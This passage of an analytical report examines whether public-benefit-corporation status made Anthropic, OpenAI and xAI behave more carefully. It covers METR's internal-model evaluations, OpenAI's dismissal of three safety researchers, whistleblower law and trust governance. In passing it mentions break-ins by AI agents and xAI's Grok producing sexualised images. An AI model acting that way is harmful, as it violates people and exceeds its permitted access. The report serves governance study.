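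There is no record of such an arrangement at xAI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of AI agents used inside companies in February and March 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations, so xAI's legal form would not have prevented it from doing the same.

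### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In its first statement, OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was or who had received it.

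The researchers replied with a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak also wrote on X that OpenAI had given the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, without giving further details, and that "talking to METR" was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and METR published a detailed report on it in late August.

Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that it was related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

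These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have given METR something that OpenAI's procedures required him to clear first. An invited evaluator usually works under a confidentiality agreement with an agreed scope, and an employee can exceed that scope in good faith. But a company that wanted to remove troublesome safety staff could also use an information-handling rule as a pretext, since most people who work closely with outsiders have probably broken one in some small way. Outsiders can't tell which happened here because there is no public information on what the researchers shared, which procedure they broke, or whether OpenAI had tolerated the same thing from others.

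OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks after the first reports, so it was evidently not trying to shut METR out. The new agreements give the company more say over how its staff's words reach the public, which fits a dispute about who controls what they say publicly. The letter also said that communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement inside OpenAI. That harm doesn't depend on who was right, because employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will hold back more than they need to.

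Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor the attorneys general of California and Delaware are known to have responded publicly. Their access and powers under the restructuring agreements put them in a good position to find out more. The Safety and Security Committee has an obvious reason to ask why the researchers were dismissed, because they worked on the risks it oversees.

### Dissent at Anthropic and xAI

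Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, covered the resignation in its newsletter that month. The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, judged current models to be low-risk but personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%. Amodei called for the industry to slow down the same month, though it is unclear whether Coxon's resignation influenced him.

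Hubinger's frankness suggests that Anthropic lets senior staff say alarming things in public. It is weaker evidence of how the company would treat an employee in Korbak's position, because Coxon chose to leave and nobody accused him of mishandling information.

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Axios relied on insiders and gave no count, so "many" could mean a few dozen people or a majority. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Six days after the report, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Staff opinion may have contributed,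 although Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September.

Staff at xAI have mostly dissented by leaving. In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer, resigned after the company told him to delete a post on X that ranked its upcoming model below some of OpenAI's. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, left on friendly terms with Musk that August to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. In February 2026 former employees told The Verge that xAI neglected safety, and one said that Musk saw safety as a kind of censorship. A month earlier, three of the company's few safety staff had announced that they were leaving.

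### What protects an employee who speaks up

California's SB 53 has the most relevant protection, and it covers all three companies. An AI developer may not punish an employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees.

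SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to journalists or a nonprofit such as METR. If OpenAI fired Korbak only because of what he told METR, the law would probably not help him much. He would have a stronger case if he had raised the same concern with a manager first and could link that to his dismissal.

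The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to pass reports to their officers and directors every quarter. A company's structure makes some difference here. At OpenAI, the directors who receive a safety report must consider only the mission. At Anthropic, the directors include the trust's appointees, but the trustees themselves have no legal right to see the reports. At xAI, the directors answer to Musk.

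Federal law also protects people who report securities fraud, and the protection is broader at listed companies. Staff at Anthropic and SpaceX therefore gained rights when their companies went public, and OpenAI's staff would too if it listed. For people who report securities fraud, a stock exchange listing has added more protection than a public purpose in the company's charter.

Company policy has been less dependable. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened their vested equity if they refused. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it. That July Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had similar clauses and said it would not enforce them. It later promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such agreements in ways that discouraged people from raising safety concerns publicly. xAI said in its August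 2025 framework that employees were protected when they reported imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, a protection that SB 53 now largely guarantees anyway.

Neither Delaware's nor Nevada's benefit corporation law protects whistleblowers, and employees can't enforce the balancing duty unless they own enough stock. A general California law protects workers who report a suspected violation of a statute to the government, so an Anthropic employee could try to claim that protection after reporting that the board had ignored its balancing duty. But the duty is so easy to satisfy that reasonable grounds for the suspicion would be hard to find.

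OpenAI's staff can also report broken promises in the restructuring agreements to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee those promises, have already negotiated with the company and can take it to court.

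## What the cases can show about the legal form

Of the three companies, Anthropic has held benefit corporation status longest and discloses the most, while xAI gave the status up and discloses the least. At least three explanations fit this pattern, so it does not establish that the form makes companies behave better. The explanations imply different outcomes if a company changed only its legal form.

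The legal form may restrain conduct, with the balancing duty and the public purpose leading directors to turn down things that an ordinary company's directors would accept. If it does, we would expect benefit corporations to respond similarly to the same demand. We would also expect a company to become more careful when it adopts the form and less careful when it drops it, and someone to enforce the duty occasionally.

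The form may instead permit restraint without requiring it. Careful and careless boards would both comply with the law, so benefit corporations could behave very differently. The form would matter only when a board wanted to give up so much profit that stockholders of an ordinary company would have a case against its board. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, cite the legal scholar Einer Elhauge for roughly this dividing line. Managers of ordinary companies can get away with modest or occasional sacrifices of profit, while those of a benefit corporation can make "substantial, salient, and ongoing" ones.

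Alternatively, careful founders may choose the form and then act as they would have without it. In that case, conduct would depend on the founders rather than the charter, and a founder who took the status for some other reason would show no special care while holding it.

### Which comparisons the dates allow

| Period | Benefit corporations | Other forms | Conduct to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
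| April 2023 to May 2024 | Anthropic, xAI | OpenAI (capped profits, under a nonprofit) | Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks; xAI did not |
| May 2024 to October 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, xAI | OpenAI and xAI released some models without timely system cards |
| Since 28 October 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | xAI, owned by SpaceX since February 2026 | The Pentagon's demand, break-ins by AI agents, Grok's sexualised images |

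Anthropic and xAI were benefit corporations at the same time for 13 months at most, and for much of that time xAI had no product. The little evidence from those months does not support the idea that the form restrains conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023, although OpenAI was not a benefit corporation then, whereas xAI published none while it was one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both been Delaware public benefit corporations since October 2025, so the legal form can't explain the differences between them. The clearest difference came when the Pentagon pressed both companies to accept all lawful uses of their models and they gave opposite answers. The Grunin Center concluded that the form "did not function as a governance constraint in this case".

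That conclusion is right about the contract, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The legal form could make two companies somewhat more careful than they would otherwise have been, even if they still behave differently from each other. Detecting this would require comparing them with companies that lack the form, or with themselves at another time, not just with each other.

OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025, so its conduct before and after can be compared. It accepted an award from the Pentagon's AI office about four months before the change and signed its classified contract four months after. Its safety committee had gained the power to delay models 13 months before the change. Apart from the duties that the two attorneys general imposed, nothing public shows that OpenAI's conduct changed when it became a PBC.

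xAI's before and after runs the other way. It was already marketing Grok as provocative while it held the status. The serious failures came after it gave up the status, which fits the idea that the form had held it back. But by then Grok had far more users, posted its own replies on X and could edit photographs, and any of these would have led to more harm under the old charter too.

Anthropic became a PBC in the year it was founded, so there is no earlier period to compare. But it has changed course while remaining a PBC with the same legal duty. In February 2026 it dropped its unconditional promise to stop, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models.

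### What else differs

The most obvious difference between the companies is who controls them. Seven co-founders run Anthropic, Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. Anthropic has its trust, and OpenAI has the Foundation and the restructuring agreements, all added by founders or regulators. xAI has none of these. OpenAI also has far more people working on safety than xAI had in 2025.

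In *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, who teaches law at Berkeley, also contrasts how the companies earn money. xAI relies on advertising inside conversations, which gives it a reason to make its chatbot hard to put down, and less constrained chatbots tend to be more engaging. SpaceX's prospectus describes Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as giving users "greater flexibility and control". Anthropic has pledged to keep advertising out of Claude, and its biggest clients are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which pay for predictability. A company with those customers would have a commercial reason to be careful whatever its charter said.

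Customers can also reward a refusal. The Grunin Center reports that removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in the days after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, while Claude became the most downloaded AI app. The public benefit and the company's interest therefore did not entirely conflict. This doesn't show that Amodei refused for the sake of sales, and Anthropic expected to lose far more from the government's ban than an app could earn.

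Anthropic could also afford restraint better than most companies. Mowshowitz found in its prospectus that it had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It has promised to spend several times that on computing power, so its finances are less secure than those figures suggest, but a company that was running out of money could hardly have paused its releases.

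Anthropic and xAI therefore differ in at least six ways: legal form, controlling people, added bodies, product, customers and staff. Any one of these, or any combination, could account for a difference in conduct:

$$2^6 - 1 = 63$$

Of those 63 combinations, 31 leave out the legal form. The combinations aren't equally likely, and the count only illustrates how little a comparison of two companies can show. More incidents at the same two companies don't help much, because the companies differ in the same six ways each time.

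Google and Meta are useful comparisons because they are ordinary corporations. Both let METR examine their most capable internal models in early 2026, and there is no record of xAI doing so. Google's grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index was close to OpenAI's. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, so an ordinary corporation has also turned down military work.

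Google has also been free to change its commitments. The Associated Press notes that the company put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. A public purpose in a charter is harder to drop than a motto, though xAI dropped its public purpose in about a year.

### How the explanations fare

The cases give the least support to the idea that the legal form restrains conduct. Benefit corporations gave opposite answers to the same demand, OpenAI did not visibly change course when it adopted the form, and there is no public record of anyone enforcing the balancing duty at any of the three companies. The cases do not rule out a weaker effect: directors who must balance several interests may ask for more information than they otherwise would, and outsiders would not see them doing so.

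The idea that the legal form permits restraint but doesn't require it fits every case, partly because it predicts so little. Its one risky prediction is that the form should make expensive sacrifices easier. Anthropic has made two such sacrifices. It refused the Pentagon at an expected cost of billions of dollars, and it held back products eleven days after its shares began trading.

A recent ruling may have made the legal protection for such decisions more valuable. Gadinis reports that in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided in July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery described the duty of an ordinary corporation's directors as having "the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", in contrast to PBC directors, who must balance stockholders' interests against others. If courts take those words literally, an ordinary board would take a real legal risk by announcing that it was giving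 up billions for humanity's sake. Most boards would avoid the risk by saying that caution protects the company's reputation and long-run value, which is probably true in Anthropic's case. No stockholder is known to have challenged either of Anthropic's decisions, so nobody has had to rely on the protection.

The idea that careful founders choose the form fits Anthropic well. The trust's lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, trace the trust to "a deep commitment among Anthropic's founders to social good". They were describing their own clients, but the founders did set up the company as a PBC when no regulator had asked them to. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, attributes the unusual structures of both OpenAI and Anthropic to founders who doubted the ordinary profit motive.

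OpenAI and xAI show that a company's choice of benefit corporation status is a poor guide to its founders' caution, particularly when the company can easily give up the status. Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit, never really chose its arrangement and could only adapt it as it needed money. Musk chose the form freely for xAI, but the company's record while it held the status shows no special care.

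Founders also cannot judge for themselves whether they are being careful. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble" really believe they are working for the good of humanity, and may not ask the right questions about how to measure it.

Even if Anthropic's founders would have acted the same way without the form, they may have had a good reason to adopt it. People sometimes bind themselves because they expect to be tempted later, or because they don't know who will succeed them. All seven founders were still at Anthropic when it went public. The structure has not yet had to restrain anyone who disagreed with them, so the cases can't show whether it would.

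### Who has used their power

Another way to look for the legal form's influence is to identify who has changed these companies' conduct and what gave them the power to do so.

| Who | Source of their power | What they can do | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders suing over the public purpose | Benefit corporation law | Sue if they hold enough shares | None |
| Founders and chief executives | Their jobs and, at Anthropic and SpaceX, special shares | Run the company; control most stockholder votes at Anthropic and SpaceX | Refused or accepted the Pentagon's terms; ended xAI's status; paused Anthropic's releases |
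| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's charter and trust agreement | Elect a majority of directors | Elected directors; no decision known to have changed |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI's charter and the restructuring agreements | Appoint every director; halt a release through its committee | Two formal requests for delay, of unknown date |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Charity law | Oppose changes at OpenAI; California can enforce its agreement in court | Kept the nonprofit in control and won the mission-only rule |
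| Employees | Their value to the company; a limited vote at Anthropic | Leave, or threaten to | Reversed the OpenAI board's decision in 2023 |

Founders, employees and attorneys general have each demonstrably changed something important without needing benefit corporation law. The only power that law gives is the stockholders' right to sue, and nobody is known to have used it at these companies.

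The trust has been slow to use its main power. According to Fried and Reiter, Anthropic's charter would give the trust the right to elect three of the five directors in May 2027, or sooner if the company raised $6 billion. Anthropic had raised far more than that by February 2026, yet the trust's appointees first formed a majority in April. The trustees may have been waiting for good candidates, and choosing badly could do more harm than choosing slowly. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the selection of five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", as quoted in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

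The table probably understates the influence of bodies that work in private. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies govern themselves because they don't have to publish much. A chief executive's refusal makes the news, but a trustee who talked a director out of a bad decision would leave no public record.

The attorneys general's success at OpenAI may also be hard to repeat, since state offices have few people for this work. The Grunin Center says they watched OpenAI closely because it is large and visible, and warns that smaller companies that drift from their missions are unlikely to get the same scrutiny.

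Delaware's statute gives the public no claim under a PBC's purpose, so outsiders who want to stop a company have to use other laws. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that they relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. The plaintiffs use the same laws against all five defendants, only two of which are benefit corporations. If the suit succeeds, the companies' public statements will have created more legal risk for them than their charters did.

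### Guardians who defeat their own purpose

If the legal form does little by itself, the bodies that companies add to it may do more. Fried and Reiter argue that such bodies can do harm. They study "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who choose their own successors. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors and a mission sharply at odds with those investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

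Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave its social mission to an 11-seat board. Independent directors held nine seats and elected one another. Unilever appointed the other two, chose the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years. The board says, for instance, that it stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont in 2008.

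In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the Israeli company that made and sold its ice cream there. The directors objected to sales in the territories Israel occupies, and Israeli law did not let the licensee stop selling only there. Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and the licensee sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving the licensee, whose licence had been about to expire, permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories.

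The board then sued Unilever twice. Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum set a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which forced out the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Some of the former directors are challenging these changes in court.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians hurt investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023, when directors who wanted a safer company nearly destroyed it. Altman came back, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, leaders whom the press described as safety-minded, later left OpenAI to start rival companies.

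The Ben & Jerry's case supports the claim about the mission fairly well, because the directors had a concrete goal and the result was the opposite. The cost to investors is harder to measure. The paper puts Unilever's loss at almost $10 billion over a very short period, while Gioino gives $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever published disappointing financial results at about the same time as the announcement, and neither figure separates the effects of the two. Fried discloses that he has given expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of these conflicts.

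The OpenAI case is weaker. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. If so, the directors tried and failed to remove a chief executive they couldn't rely on, but this was not a safety effort that backfired. Fried and Reiter accept that the motives are uncertain and reply that the damage was the same either way. It is also unclear whether the dismissal made OpenAI less safe, since Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway and nobody has measured the effect of their departures.

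*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It blames an unchecked parent company whose motives differed from its subsidiary's, and argues that the law should give the subsidiary more protection. On that reading, the directors failed because they had too little power. They could object to a licence, but Unilever controlled the staff and the website, and its chief executive added a sentence to the board's announcement against the board's wishes. This is a serious objection to treating the case like OpenAI's, whose directors in 2023 had complete legal control of the business and failed because the employees would not work for them.

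Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, has the more common worry that guardians will do too little. Fried and Reiter quote his view that "[e]ven creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because companies like OpenAI need enormous sums from investors. *Artificial Intelligence* predicts a similar "amoral drift" and points to employees paid in shares, who may care more about the company's value than its mission. In November 2026, Tallarita and Frazier discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts starkly with profit (*Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier 2026).

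The record since 2023 fits Tallarita's worry better. OpenAI's committee has formally asked for two delays, and there is no public sign that Anthropic's trust has blocked anything. Fried and Reiter also doubt that OpenAI's present directors will repeat 2023. They expect the danger to return over decades, as successors nobody can now foresee replace them. That is a reasonable worry about any body that chooses its own members, but two failures, one after twenty quiet years, are weak evidence of how often it would happen.

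They favour Anthropic's arrangement because of the stockholders' failsafe against the trust, which they call a "kill switch". But they published the paper in May 2026, before the founders had their 50.1% share, and outside investors may now be unable to use the switch without the founders.

None of this is evidence for or against the benefit corporation itself, because OpenAI's business was a limited liability company in 2023 and the Ben & Jerry's directors got their power from the terms of the sale to Unilever. Fried and Reiter do examine whether the balancing duty could protect investors against guardians, and find that it offers very little protection. People who worry about the mission similarly complain that the duty does little to protect it.

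### Benefit corporations outside AI

Three companies are a tiny sample, and thousands of other benefit corporations ought to supply a better one. The difficulty is finding them. Colorado and New York account for more than three-quarters of those that the Grunin Center could confirm:

$$\frac{3{,}057 + 2{,}170}{6{,}824} \approx 77\%$$

The total also includes companies that may no longer be active. Of Colorado's 3,057, only about 1,000 were in good standing in April 2026. Sixteen states, including Delaware and Nevada, have benefit corporations, but the center could find no complete public list of them. Researchers therefore can't easily count the companies that chose the same laws as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, let alone work out how many have converted in or out, so xAI's quiet exit may be typical or very unusual.

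The business law scholar J. Haskell Murray checked early benefit corporations for *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) and found that fewer than one in ten had complied with the reporting rules. Many were small, new companies that may not have known about the duty, so the figure is a poor guide to how a company with Anthropic's lawyers would behave. But it does suggest that stockholders and state officials seldom insist on the report.

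Lawsuits are rarer still. In 2022, more than eight years after Delaware began offering the form, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini wrote that no case law dealt specifically with PBCs, whereas thousands of cases guide ordinary corporations. A court has since contrasted the two duties in *Drakes Landing*, but it didn't say how much profit a board may give up. The legal scholars Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, whom Fried and Reiter cite, doubt that the form can move directors away from maximising stockholder value at all.

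A few benefit corporations are listed on stock exchanges, including the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, according to the Associated Press. All are much smaller than Anthropic. Veeva is the most useful for judging the legal form because it went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a benefit corporation in 2021. A researcher could compare the same listed company before and after the change, with most of its business unchanged. No such comparison is possible for the AI companies. But Veeva sells software to drug companies and has never had to decide whether to release a product that might help someone build a weapon.
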